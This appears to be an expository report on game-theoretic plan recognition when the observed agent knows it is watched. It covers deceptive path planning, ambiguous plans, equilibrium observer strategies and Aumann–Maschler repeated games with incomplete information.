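# Game-theoretic plan recognition when the observed agent knows it is being watched

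## Why being watched changes plan recognition

Plan recognition is the problem of inferring an agent's goal, and the sequence of actions it plans to take to reach that goal, from what it does. Goal recognition is the part of the problem that concerns only the goal. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked on both for more than forty years. The intended uses include tutoring programs that notice where a student has gone wrong, smart homes, network intrusion detection and airport security. In every version, an actor performs the actions, and an observer sees some or all of them and draws the inference.

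Most work on plan recognition assumes that the actor behaves as it would if nobody were watching. This report covers actors who know they are being observed and benefit when the observer misjudges their plans. An attacker who wants the guards to reinforce the east gate has a reason to walk towards it for a while, and guards who know this have a reason to doubt that the east gate is the real target. Each side's best choice then depends on what the other side does, which makes this a problem for game theory.

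### Reading a destination from detours

A small grid shows how recognition works when the agent isn't trying to mislead its observer. In *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains*, Ang, Chan and colleagues (2017) put an agent in cell E3 of a grid with rows lettered from A at the top and columns numbered from 1 at the left. The agent can step up, down, left or right, and it is heading for one of three goals: G1 in B1, G2 in A5 or G3 in C5. If it always takes a shortest path, a first step left means the goal is G1, because no shortest path to G2 or G3 starts that way. A first step right means the goal is G2 or G3. A first step up doesn't rule out any of the goals, because shortest paths to all three can start that way.

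This all-or-nothing reasoning fails as soon as the agent wastes a step. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner (2010) describe this problem in their earlier method, which kept a goal only if some optimal plan for it contained the observed actions. In their example, an agent wanders across an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals, and the earlier method rejects all six because the agent's path fits no shortest route to any of them.

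Their replacement ranks the goals instead of striking them out. For each candidate goal, a planner (a program that searches for cheap sequences of actions) computes two costs: that of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and that of the cheapest plan that does not. If including the observations makes the plan much dearer, the goal explains them badly. Writing $\Delta$ for the first cost minus the second, Ramírez and Geffner set the odds of seeing the observations $O$, given the goal $G$, at

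$$\frac{P(O \mid G)}{P(\text{not } O \mid G)} = e^{-\beta \Delta}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. Bayes' rule does the rest. The observer starts with a prior, its probability for each goal before seeing anything, multiplies each prior by the likelihood $P(O \mid G)$, and rescales the results to sum to one. What comes out is the posterior, its probabilities after seeing the actions. On the wandering path, goals A, B and C lead for the first three steps, C and D lead after the seventh, and after the eleventh only E is left, which is where the agent was going.

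For movement on a map there is a simpler version. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, replace $\Delta$ by the plain detour: the cost of the cheapest route to the goal through the observed points, minus the cost of the cheapest route to the goal, full stop. They prove that the two quantities agree unless every cheapest route to the goal runs through the observed points. With equal priors, the probability of a goal is then proportional to $1/(1+e^{\beta \cdot \text{detour}})$. On the three-goal grid, with $\beta = 1$, an agent that steps left once and then left again produces these figures:

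| Goal | Shortest route from E3 | Detour after one step left | Probability | Detour after two steps left | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.93 |
| G2 | 6 | 2 | 0.16 | 4 | 0.03 |
| G3 | 4 | 2 | 0.16 | 4 | 0.03 |

The constant $\beta$ expresses how much the observer trusts the agent to care about the same costs as the observer does. Even slight detours count heavily against a goal when $\beta$ is above 1, but they hardly count when it is close to 0.

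This works well on the problems Ramírez and Geffner tried. They generated plans for a hidden goal in six domains, showed the recognizer a fraction of the actions, and checked whether the hidden goal was among the top-ranked ones. With an optimal planner and half of the actions visible, the hidden goal was always among them. With only a tenth visible, it was among them in 75 to 100 percent of problems, depending on the domain. One domain involved a hacker attacking a set of servers, but the hacker's actions were sampled from an optimal plan for the hidden goal, which didn't take the system administrator into account.

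The whole method assumes that an agent pursuing a goal is more likely to follow an efficient plan than an inefficient one. Ramírez and Geffner call this very reasonable, and it is for an agent with nothing to hide. But if the agent on the grid wants G3 and would like the observer to protect G1, it can mislead the observer by stepping left. That step adds two moves in all and leads the observer to give the wrong goal a probability of 68 percent. Masters and Sardina prove that the detour formula's ranking of goals depends only on the agent's starting and current positions. If the agent then steps back to E3, the observer therefore returns to exactly even odds, as if the agent had never gone left. A human guard would probably find the excursion suspicious, but the formula counts a detour against every goal it doesn't serve and never as evidence of deception.

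### Keyhole, intended and adversarial recognition

Researchers have long classified recognition problems by how the agent responds to the observer. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, takes the terms "intended" and "keyhole" recognition from a 1981 paper by Cohen, Perrault and Allen. In intended recognition, the observer can assume that the agent is deliberately arranging its actions to make its intentions clear, as a speaker chooses words to be understood, while in keyhole recognition the observer can't assume this. Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2025), in *Speed vs Accuracy in Goal Recognition for Time-Sensitive Applications*, give the three-way division now in use: a keyhole agent does not change its behaviour because of the observer, an intended-recognition agent tries to reveal its goal, and an adversarial agent tries to hide it. Pereira (2020),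 in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, uses "obstructed" to mean roughly the same as "adversarial".

Researchers use the word "adversarial" in different ways. In *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka (2014) call recognition adversarial whenever the actor's goals oppose the observer's, but they consider only adversaries who don't know they are being watched or don't care. Someone who leaves a suitcase in a crowded hall may be hostile and still be a keyhole case. Hostility alone changes inference little, because an enemy who ignores the observer leaves the same sort of undistorted evidence as a friend who does. Inference becomes harder when the actor's behaviour responds to being observed, and the rest of this report uses "adversarial" in that sense.

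Early work on hostile agents did not go this far. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, Geib and Goldman (2001) assume that a hostile agent will hide some of its actions, and show how to infer them. In their example, a network monitor reports a break-in and then deleted log files. The library of known attack plans requires an intruder to scan the system before breaking in, and someone must have deleted the log files, so the intruder must have done both the scan and the clean-up unseen. Allowing at most three hidden actions, the program finds nine possible histories and rates theft and vandalism equally likely.

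Lisý, Píbil and colleagues (2012), who built one of the early formal recognition games, object in *Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition* that earlier research treats observations as if they had gone missing by accident. That assumption suits an honest agent watched by a faulty sensor, but an intruder who can choose which actions to conceal will presumably conceal the ones that distinguish theft from vandalism. The gaps are then a different kind of evidence, and interpreting them requires a theory of how the intruder chooses what to conceal.

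### The observer needs what the actor is still choosing

Why can't the observer just use better likelihoods, ones that allow for some deception? It helps to write out what Bayes' rule asks for at each step. Let $b(g)$ be the observer's current probability that the goal is $g$, and let $\gamma(e \mid g)$ be the probability that an actor bound for $g$ makes the move $e$. After seeing $e$, the new probability is

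$$b'(g) = \frac{b(g)\,\gamma(e \mid g)}{\sum_{h} b(h)\,\gamma(e \mid h)}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidate goals. In the cost-based recognizer, $\gamma$ comes from the detour formula, and the observer can fix it before the agent moves. But when the actor is strategic, $\gamma$ *is* the actor's strategy. The actor picks those probabilities, and it picks them with an eye to what the observer will conclude from each move.

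In the grid example, suppose the observer treats a step left as strong evidence for G1. Actors bound for G3 will then start stepping left to mislead the observer. Once they do so often enough, a step left is no longer evidence for G1, and a sensible observer stops reacting to it. The two wasted moves then gain the actors nothing, so they stop making them. A step left becomes reliable evidence for G1 again, the observer goes back to believing it, and the cycle repeats.

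No value of $\beta$ lets the observer escape this loop. Lowering $\beta$ flattens the posterior, but with equal priors the goal with the smallest detour remains the most probable for every positive $\beta$, and at $\beta = 0$ the observer ignores what it sees. The formula cannot represent an actor who steps left *because* its goal is on the right.

In *Deceptive Path Planning*, Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) ask two questions. How should an agent plan its route if it doesn't know how the observer draws inferences? And how should the observer interpret the route if the agent may be deceiving it? Each answer depends on the other. The same problem arises in computation. Ang and colleagues point out that the obvious strategy for an observer, protecting whichever target currently looks most likely, requires the adversary's strategy from the start of the game, because the likelihoods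 can't be computed without it. The problem arises whichever side has the secret. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026) study a defender who knows which asset is real and an attacker who has to guess, and they define the attacker's posterior only relative to a given strategy of the defender.

Solving for the strategies and the beliefs together resolves this problem. The actor's type is its private information, which here is its true goal. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which every move is optimal given the beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever that rule applies. The rule does not apply when the actor makes a move that no type's strategy includes, because the denominator above is then zero. *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026), which deals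 with games in continuous time, notes that it is unclear how the observer should update its beliefs in this case.

### Games, values and guarantees

Getting numerical results requires a few more ideas from game theory. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other loses. This suits recognition problems where the only thing at stake is whether the observer protects the right target in time. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given strategy of the other side. A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Mixed strategies matter here because an actor who can predict exactly how the observer will interpret each move can pick one the observer will misread. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither side gains by changing only its own.

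In a zero-sum game, the two sides can play an equilibrium without correctly guessing each other's strategies, which is a large part of its appeal to a defender. The guarantee of an observer's strategy is the lowest expected payoff it yields against any strategy the actor might use. The observer can choose the strategy with the highest guarantee, and the actor can choose the strategy that keeps the observer's best expected payoff as low as possible. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, on which Bernardini and colleagues rely, shows that these two payoffs are equal when each side has finitely many strategies. This shared payoff is the value of the game, and a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when each strategy achieves it.

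So the observer can escape the loop without ever learning $\gamma$. It picks the strategy with the best worst case, and its expected payoff is at least the value of the game whatever the actor does. If the actor blunders, the observer may do better. Lisý and colleagues add that the calculation is still worth doing when the actor's interests are not exactly opposed to the observer's: the resulting strategy may no longer be the best available, but its guarantee holds against any adversary. (This does assume that the observer has its own payoffs right, and that the real actor has no moves that the model left out.)

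### A feint between two goals

Here is about the smallest game that has the whole problem in it, invented for the purpose of illustration. There are two goals, left and right, and the actor wants one of them with equal probability; lopsided odds would change the numbers. The actor's first move points left or right. An honest move points to its true goal, and a feint points to the other one. The observer sees the move and guesses the goal. It earns 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. A feint also costs the actor an amount $c$ between 0 and 1, say in lost time, and since the game is zero-sum that amount goes to the observer. With $c = 0.2$, the observer's payoffs are:

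| | Actor moves honestly | Actor feints |
|---|---|---|
| Observer follows the move | 1 | 0.2 |
| Observer guesses the opposite | 0 | 1.2 |

An observer who always trusts the move is like the cost-based recognizer on the grid. The actor feints every time, so the observer is always wrong and its payoff is only the 0.2 that the actor loses by feinting. If the observer instead ignores the move and guesses by tossing a coin, the actor has no reason to feint, so it moves honestly and the observer's payoff is 0.5.

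Can the observer do better than the coin? Let it follow the move with probability $p$. Against an honest actor it earns $p$. Against a feint it is right with probability $1-p$ and collects $c$ on top, so it earns $1-p+c$. Its guarantee is the smaller of these two amounts. Raising $p$ increases one and decreases the other, so the guarantee is highest where they are equal:

$$p = 1 - p + c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1+c}{2}$$

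With $c = 0.2$, the observer should follow the move 60 percent of the time. It then earns 0.6 on average whether the actor is honest, feints, or mixes the two.

No observer strategy guarantees more than 0.6. Suppose the actor feints with probability $f$, whichever goal it has. An observer who follows the move earns $(1-f) + fc$, and one who guesses the opposite earns $f + fc$. The actor minimizes the larger of these by making them equal, which happens at $f = 1/2$. The observer then earns $(1+c)/2 = 0.6$ whatever it does. Since the observer can also secure 0.6, that is the value of the game.

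At this equilibrium the observer is right only half the time, no more often than if it flipped a coin. The actor feints on exactly half of its moves, so the observer's posterior about the goal after seeing a move is 50–50, the same as its prior. The 0.6 consists of 0.5 from correct guesses and 0.1 from feints, which happen half the time and add 0.2 each.

The observer follows the move 60 percent of the time even though it has learnt nothing from it. Given its beliefs, both guesses are equally good, so the beliefs alone would allow any ratio. The effect on the actor determines the ratio. If the observer tossed a coin, the actor would stop feinting and the observer's payoff would drop back to 0.5. Following the move more often than not lowers the actor's payoff from moving honestly, so that feinting is no worse for the actor despite its penalty. The observer does better than it would by ignoring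 the move because the actor keeps feinting and incurs that penalty.

The actor can reach the same value in other ways, such as always moving left whatever its goal. Half of those moves are feints, so the posterior is still 50–50 and the observer still earns 0.6. If the observer expected this but saw a move to the right, Bayes' rule would not determine its belief about the goal. The observer could still secure 0.6 without that belief by following any move with probability 0.6.

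The value of watching depends on $c$, the actor's loss from a feint. When $c$ is zero, the game's value is 0.5 and the observer gains nothing by watching. When $c$ equals what a correct guess is worth, the value is 1 and the observer can believe what it sees. The extra 0.1 is a real gain only if the actor's loss helps the observer, as when lost time gives a defender longer to reinforce a target. A defender who cares only about naming the right goal gains nothing from that loss and is right half the time.

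## Deceiving an observer whose method is known and fixed

One way to avoid the loop is to assume that the observer uses a fixed recognition method, such as the cost-based one, and that the actor knows which method it is. The actor can then work out what the observer will believe after any sequence of moves and search for the most misleading sequence, without having to solve a game.

### Exaggerated and ambiguous routes

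Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, did this for a robot that reaches for one of two bottles while a person tries to guess which. They assume an observer who, like the cost-based recognizer, counts detours against a goal. After seeing part of the path, the observer's probability for the goal $G$ is

$$P(G \mid \text{path}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P(G)\,e^{-\text{detour}(G)}$$

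where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. As before, only the start and the current position matter.

An exaggerated path makes the observer believe in a chosen decoy. The robot picks the path that maximizes the decoy's probability, added up over the whole movement:

$$\max_{\text{path}} \int P(G_{\text{decoy}} \mid \text{path up to } t)\,dt$$

For an ambiguous path, the robot instead minimizes the gap between the probabilities of the two goals, $\int |P(G_{\text{true}}) - P(G_{\text{decoy}})|\,dt$. In both cases the program starts from the straight, predictable path and bends it in small steps that each improve the integral. This takes less than a second for an arm with seven joints.

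The earlier grid shows the difference. Drop G2, so that the actor in E3 wants G3 (in C5) and the only decoy is G1 (in B1). With equal priors and a cost of 1 per step, the formula gives:

| Route to G3 | Cells visited | Steps | Observer's probability for G3 after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then up | E4, E5, D5, C5 | 4 | 0.88, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 |
| Ambiguous | D3, C3, C4, C5 | 4 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 |
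| Exaggerated | E2, D2, C2, C3, C4, C5 | 6 | 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 |

The ambiguous route adds no steps here, because shortest routes to both goals can begin by going up. The exaggerated route adds two steps, but it makes the observer confident in the wrong goal for a while instead of merely unsure.

People respond roughly as the model predicts. Dragan and colleagues showed 313 participants a clip of a moving disc, cut off at one of six points, and asked which goal it was heading for. The exaggerated path misled the most people, followed by the ambiguous one. A path that switched back and forth between the goals was the least effective. But many of those who saw the ambiguous path were very confident that the disc was heading for one side, even though it was moving straight up the middle and the formula gives each goal a probability of 50%.

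### The last point at which a route can deceive

In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) study how close an actor can get to its goal before this kind of observer works out where it is going. They call a step deceptive if some other goal looks at least as probable as the true one, and the last such step on a route is its last deceptive point. The actor wants this point to come late, but counting steps would reward walking in circles around a decoy. Masters and Sardina therefore measure progress as the lowest path cost from the start to the goal minus the lowest path cost from the current position to the goal.

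Both deceptive routes in the table stop deceiving at C3, two steps short of G3, and no other route does better. To see why, let $a$ be the cheapest cost from the start to the true goal, $b$ the cheapest cost from the start to the decoy, and $c$ the cheapest cost between the two goals. Walk from the true goal towards the decoy, and let $r$ be the distance at which the two become equally probable. The observer compares how much nearer each goal has come since the start, so at that point

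$$r - a = (c - r) - b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{a - b + c}{2}$$

On the grid this is $(4 - 5 + 5)/2 = 2$. With several decoys, the radius is the smallest $r$. Inside that radius the true goal is always the most probable one, whatever route the actor took. Putting G2 back into the example shrinks the radius to zero, because a shortest route to G2 runs through G3. An actor heading for G3 can then appear to be heading for G2 until it stops.

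Masters and Sardina compared several ways of reaching the edge of the radius on 50 problems from video-game maps, each with three decoys. The shortest paths had an average length of 215.9. Walking to a decoy first and then to the true goal was deceptive at every checkpoint before the radius, but it raised the average length to 375.2. Heading straight for the tipping point averaged 245.2, but 8 to 38 percent of those paths revealed the goal, depending on the checkpoint. The best method was a search that excludes every step at which the true goal becomes the most likely one. Its paths were deceptive at every checkpoint and averaged 248.7, about 15 percent longer than the shortest paths.

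These figures apply to the recognizer that Masters and Sardina used to compute the routes, not to an observer playing an equilibrium strategy. Masters and Sardina point out that a person would stop believing in the decoy as soon as the actor walked through it without stopping, whereas the formula keeps rating the decoy as more likely than the real goal until the actor gets back to the tipping point.

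### Observations that fit several goals

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) uses no probabilities. The observer sees sensor readings, not the actions themselves, and several actions can produce the same reading. It gets the readings only once the plan is over. Its belief is the set of states that the readings allow. For each reading in turn, it applies every possible action to every state in the set and keeps the results that would have produced that reading. Because the observer gets the readings after the plan ends, only the final set matters. A plan is $k$-ambiguous if it reaches the true goal and the final set contains states that satisfy at least $k$ of the candidate goals.

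In a simplified version of their main example, a port holds one red crate, and the observer knows this. The port can receive another crate, which may be red, blue or green, and can load a crate onto a ship. The sensors report only "received" or "loaded". The actor wants a red crate on the ship, and the observer considers all three colours possible.

If the actor loads first, the ship must be carrying the red crate, since there was nothing else to load. The observer then knows the goal, and the later delivery doesn't change that. If the actor receives a delivery first, the port may hold two red crates, a red and a blue, or a red and a green. When the observer then sees "loaded", the crate on the ship may be any of the three colours, so the plan is 3-ambiguous. Both plans have the same number of actions, one delivery and one loading.

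### A friend and an enemy watching at once

An actor may want to convey information to an ally while hiding it from an enemy. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, handle this by keeping a separate set of possible states for each observer. The method works only if the two observers have different sensors and the actor knows both.

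In an example from *Signaling Friends*, a truck has to deliver two of four packages. Two are at factory A and two at factory B, so the goal could be any of six pairs. The friendly observer can read from a barcode which factory a package came from, but the hostile observer can't tell the packages apart. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friend can narrow the goal to four pairs. If it takes both from A, the friend knows the exact pair. The enemy has six candidates in both cases. The paper scores a plan by the number of goals the enemy considers possible minus the number the friend does, divided by the largest possible difference. The first plan scores $(6-4)/5 = 0.4$ and the second $(6-1)/5 = 1$.

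On small problems, an integer program finds the plan with the best score for a given length, but it could not handle the three larger test domains. A heuristic search reached average scores of 0.24 to 0.36 on those, so the actor often can't keep the enemy much more confused than the friend.

### When the observer can rerun the planner

A $k$-ambiguous plan guarantees that the readings are compatible with $k$ goals. This guarantee depends only on the domain and its sensors, and it is enough against an observer who just checks which goals are compatible with the readings. But an observer who has the actor's planning program can run it once per goal and check which run produces the observed readings. Suppose the port's program returns "received, loaded" for red and "received, received, loaded" for blue. Each sequence is compatible with all three colours, but this observer can tell red from blue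 by the number of deliveries.

Exaggeration fails in the same way. On the two-goal grid, a program that always exaggerates sends actors bound for G3 to the left and actors bound for G1 to the right. An observer who knows this infers the opposite goal from the first step and is always right. The ambiguous route works better because actors bound for either goal can go up through D3 to C3 and separate only there.

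Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in an earlier version of the *Unified Framework* paper, concede that their ambiguity holds only if the observer has no access to the planning process, and suggest adding random noise to the search. The 2019 version fixes this with a program that picks a random set of $k$ goals, including the true one, and then a random member of the set as a stand-in. The program searches for a plan for the stand-in whose readings fit all $k$ goals, and keeps only the readings. It then looks for a plan that produces the same readings and reaches the true goal. Since the readings depend on the randomly chosen set and stand-in, an observer can't single out the true goal by rerunning the program. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly rational observer identifies it with probability at most $1/k$.

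The bound holds only if the priors are equal, since an observer who was already 90 percent sure of red can guess red. It also requires every goal in the set to be equally likely to lead to that set. This can fail because, when no plan exists for the chosen set, the program tries another one containing the true goal. Say $k = 2$ and plans exist for the pairs {A, B} and {A, C} but not for {B, C}. An actor heading for B always ends up with {A, B}, but an actor heading for A does so only half the time. An observer who sees that the readings fit A and B should give B a probability of two thirds.

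*Signaling Friends* states the same $1/k$ bound for the enemy, this time explicitly assuming equal priors, and a matching bound for the friend. But its proof only counts the goals that fit the readings, and its search aims directly at the true goal rather than a randomly chosen substitute. This establishes ambiguity for an observer who knows the domain, but not for one who also reruns the search.

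For routes on a map, Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2020), in *An Optimization Approach to Robust Goal Obfuscation*, get robustness by planning for all the destinations together. Their program outputs a set of paths, at least one to each destination, and they assume that the observer may learn the set. They try to minimise the distance the actor still has to travel when the observed part of its path fits only one destination. The program finds the lowest-cost set that keeps this distance below a chosen limit for every path, though on some maps the distance cannot go below a certain minimum at any path cost. They compared the program on a 10-by-10 grid with an earlier method that planned the most deceptive path to each destination separately. Once the observer had learned the earlier method's paths, an actor heading for one isolated destination revealed it immediately, whereas the jointly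 planned set, at the same cost, hid it for four steps.

Bernardini and colleagues rule out only certainty, so the observer may still have a good guess. The actor chooses at random among its paths to a destination. If one path leads to A and three lead to B, and only one of those three starts like the path to A, an observer who sees that start should favour A by three to one.

### Beliefs and decisions

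Even a plan that survives rerunning depends on the actor's model of what the observer can see. Most other plans also depend on a guess about how the observer reasons. Masters and Sardina state that their observer is naive and doesn't expect deception. Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler, in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, criticize existing methods for assuming perfect knowledge of the model. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) still make a guess about the observer's reasoning in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*. They assume an adversary who uses inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that estimate what an agent wants from its behaviour. In their network-defence simulations, the deceptive system misled three such methods and kept at least 98 percent of the reward it could have earned by ignoring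 the adversary.

Kim and colleagues define deception by what the adversary comes to believe, and note that the adversary need not have any payoffs of its own. But an actor usually cares about what the observer does, which depends on the observer's payoffs as well as its beliefs. On the exaggerated route, the observer gives G3 a probability of 12 percent for three steps. If losing G3 would hurt it ten times as much as losing G1, it should guard G3 anyway, and the actor has wasted two steps. If the two goals matter equally, the observer guards G1 whether it thinks G1 is 55 percent likely or 88 percent, so the actor gains nothing by exaggerating further. The actor therefore needs to know the observer's payoffs to judge how much deception is worthwhile, and an observer with payoffs has a reason to change its method.

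The defence of one-sided planning is that many observers don't change their methods. An automated recognizer may use the same formula for years, and a person has little reason to suspect a trick in a first encounter. Masters and Sardina claim only that their method works against such observers. For movement, the method also takes little computation, because the actor solves one optimization and doesn't have to find an equilibrium. Planning with sensors takes more. On block-stacking problems, the rerun-proof method took 197 seconds on average, compared with one second for an ordinary optimal plan.

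Dragan and colleagues tested how long the advantage lasts by having 51 people play six rounds. In each round, participants guessed the robot's goal halfway through its movement, then watched where it went. In the first round, the exaggerated path fooled everyone, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40 percent. By the sixth round, the ambiguous path was fooling more people than the exaggerated one.

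They had expected this, and had also prepared a strategy from a small game equivalent to the feint game with $c = 0$, where the robot lies half the time at equilibrium. A robot that lied in the first round and then followed this strategy fooled people more often over the six rounds than either fixed strategy did. Every participant saw the same sequence, which happened to contain four lies and two honest movements, so anyone who always trusted the robot was wrong in four of the six rounds.

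## Aumann and Maschler on how much private information to reveal

The robot in Dragan and colleagues' six-round experiment had a new goal in every round, so information it revealed in one round could not hurt it in the next. Many actors keep the same secret for much longer. A smuggler who uses one warehouse all year benefits every week from the observer not knowing about it, but each delivery is also a clue, so the observer is likely to find the warehouse sooner if the smuggler uses it more often.

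In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how much of a secret to use, with nuclear disarmament in mind. In Hart (2006), *An interview with Robert Aumann*, Aumann recalls that the consulting firm Mathematica began working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1964, on the Geneva negotiations with the Soviet Union. Neither side knew how many weapons the other held. The talks were repeated, so the Soviets could learn something from an American proposal in one round and use it in the next. Aumann sums up the theory in the interview by saying that "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it". He and Maschler, later joined by Richard Stearns, wrote it up in reports to the agency between 1966 and 1968. The reports were hard to get. Sorin, in *Reviews and Comments*, describes relying on a colleague for copies in 1978, and the reports did not come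 out as a book until 1995.

### The repeated game

Renault (2008), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, sets out the standard model. Chance picks one of several payoff tables, with probabilities that both sides know, and only the actor learns which table, called its type, was picked. The two sides then play that table repeatedly. In each round the actor picks a row while the observer picks a column, and both then see the two choices. The game is zero-sum, and the number in the chosen cell is the actor's gain. This number is not announced during play, because an observer who saw its own losses could often infer the type from them. Each side cares about its average payoff over many rounds.

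Suppose there are two types, and let $p$ be the observer's probability for type 1. The actor can always choose its rows with the same probabilities whichever type it is. The observer then learns nothing about the type, and the two sides are playing an average table, in which each cell is $p$ times the type 1 number plus $1-p$ times the type 2 number. This is the non-revealing game, and $u(p)$ is its value. The actor can therefore secure $u(p)$ per round, and whether it can do better depends on the tables.

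The first report, which Aumann (2025) reprints as *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament*, considers a player who can't benefit from his information in the long run, one who should disclose all of it, and one who should disclose only part. The three games below show these cases. Each entry lists the actor's payoffs against the observer's columns, from left to right.

| Game | Type 1, top row | Type 1, bottom row | Type 2, top row | Type 2, bottom row |
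|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding game | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Open game | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Lottery game | 4, 0, 2 | 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, −2 | 0, 4, 2 |

### Hide, reveal, or reveal a little

In the hiding game, type 1 can gain only by playing top and type 2 only by playing bottom. If each does so and the types are equally likely ($p = 1/2$), the actor earns 1/2 on average in the first round, because the observer has to guess the column. But the actor's choice of row reveals the type, so from then on the observer plays right against type 1 and left against type 2, and the actor earns nothing.

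If the actor ignores its type and plays top with probability $x$, it earns $xp$ against left and $(1-x)(1-p)$ against right. The smaller of these payoffs is largest at $x = 1-p$, where both equal $p(1-p)$. So $u(p) = p(1-p)$, which is 1/4 at even odds, and the actor earns that in every round. The two plans tie over two rounds, but over more rounds the actor does better by ignoring its type.

The open game has the same layout with losses in place of gains, so $u(p) = -p(1-p)$ and an actor who ignores its type loses 1/4 per round. Type 1's bottom row is all zeros, and so is type 2's top row. If each type plays its row of zeros, the observer learns the type after one round but cannot use this to reduce the actor's payoff. The actor should therefore reveal its type fully, which earns it 0.

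In the lottery game, the observer can guess the actor's type by playing the left or middle column. Middle loses nothing against type 1 and left loses nothing against type 2, but a wrong guess loses 4. The right column is a hedge. It loses the observer 2 when the actor's row suits its type (top for type 1, bottom for type 2) and gains the observer 2 when it doesn't. An actor who always plays the suitable row reveals its type, and the observer guesses correctly from then on. If the actor ignores its type, its row is suitable only half the time, and the observer breaks even by hedging. Both plans earn the actor 0 in the long run.

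Now let the actor choose a row once, by a lottery that picks the suitable row with probability $m$, and then play that row for ever. An observer who guesses the type that the row suits is wrong with probability $1-m$ and loses $4(1-m)$ on average. An observer who hedges loses $2m - 2(1-m) = 4m-2$. The actor wants the smaller of the two to be as large as possible, so it sets

$$4(1-m) = 4m - 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{3}{4}$$

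and earns 1 per round whichever reply the observer chooses. By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees top moves from a probability of 1/2 for type 1 to 3/4, and one who sees bottom moves to 1/4. After that first round the actor's moves carry no more news.

### Splitting the belief

In the lottery game the actor replaced a belief of 1/2 by a fair gamble between 1/4 and 3/4. Aumann and Maschler's splitting lemma generalizes this: the actor can give the observer any set of posteriors that average out to the prior. To produce the posterior $p_s$ with probability $\lambda_s$, type $k$ sends the signal $s$ (here, a choice of row) with probability

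$$\frac{\lambda_s \, p_s(k)}{p(k)}$$

where $p(k)$ is the prior probability of type $k$. For type 1 and the top row this is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 \div \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$, as before.

On a graph of $u$, splitting means choosing two points on the curve, one on each side of the prior, and joining them with a straight line. The height of the line at the prior is what the actor earns. The best it can do at each prior is the smallest concave function that lies on or above $u$, written $\text{cav}\,u$. A string pulled tight over the top of the graph would have this shape. In the hiding game $u$ is a single hump, so the string lies on the curve and splitting gains nothing. In the open game $u$ sags between two ends at zero, and the string runs straight from one end to the other. In the lottery game

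$$u(p) = \min\{4p,\; 4(1-p),\; |4p-2|\}$$

which has peaks of height 1 at $p = 1/4$ and $p = 3/4$ and drops to 0 between them. The string runs level from peak to peak, at a height of 1.

Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the repeated game is $\text{cav}\,u(p)$. The actor can secure this value with a single lottery at the start.

Renault's proof rules out the possibility that the actor could earn more by revealing its secret gradually, because it limits how much the observer's belief can change over the game. Before each round, the observer's expected belief after the round equals its current belief, so the squared changes in the probability of a type add up, in expectation, to at most $p(1-p)$, which is 1/4 at even odds. The expected number of rounds in which the belief moves by ten percentage points or more is therefore at most 25, however long the game lasts. The proof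 also shows that the belief moves exactly as much, on average, as the actor's choice of row depends on its type. In nearly all rounds, then, the actor plays almost as if it didn't know its type, and it can't earn much more than $u$ at the observer's current belief.

### An observer who doesn't know the lottery

The budget argument uses the observer's posterior, which the observer can compute only if it knows the actor's strategy. Assuming this knowledge is legitimate in a proof about the value of a finite game, but risky when choosing how to play. Suppose the observer in the lottery game expects the three-quarters lottery, sees top, and settles on the middle column, which is one of its two best replies. A type 2 actor who opens with top and keeps playing it will then earn 4 in every round instead of 1.

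For this game there is a simple strategy that no bluff can exploit. The observer looks only at the actor's previous row. After top it tosses a coin between middle and right, and after bottom it tosses a coin between left and right. The actor's expected payoffs are then:

| Actor's previous row and current row | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same row twice | 1 | 1 |
| Top, then bottom | −1 | 3 |
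| Bottom, then top | 3 | −1 |

Switching rows gains the actor 2 in one direction and loses it 2 in the other, and the actor must switch back before it can switch the same way again. Its average therefore can't stay above 1, whatever its type and whatever it does. The observer holds the actor to the value of the game without forming any belief about its type.

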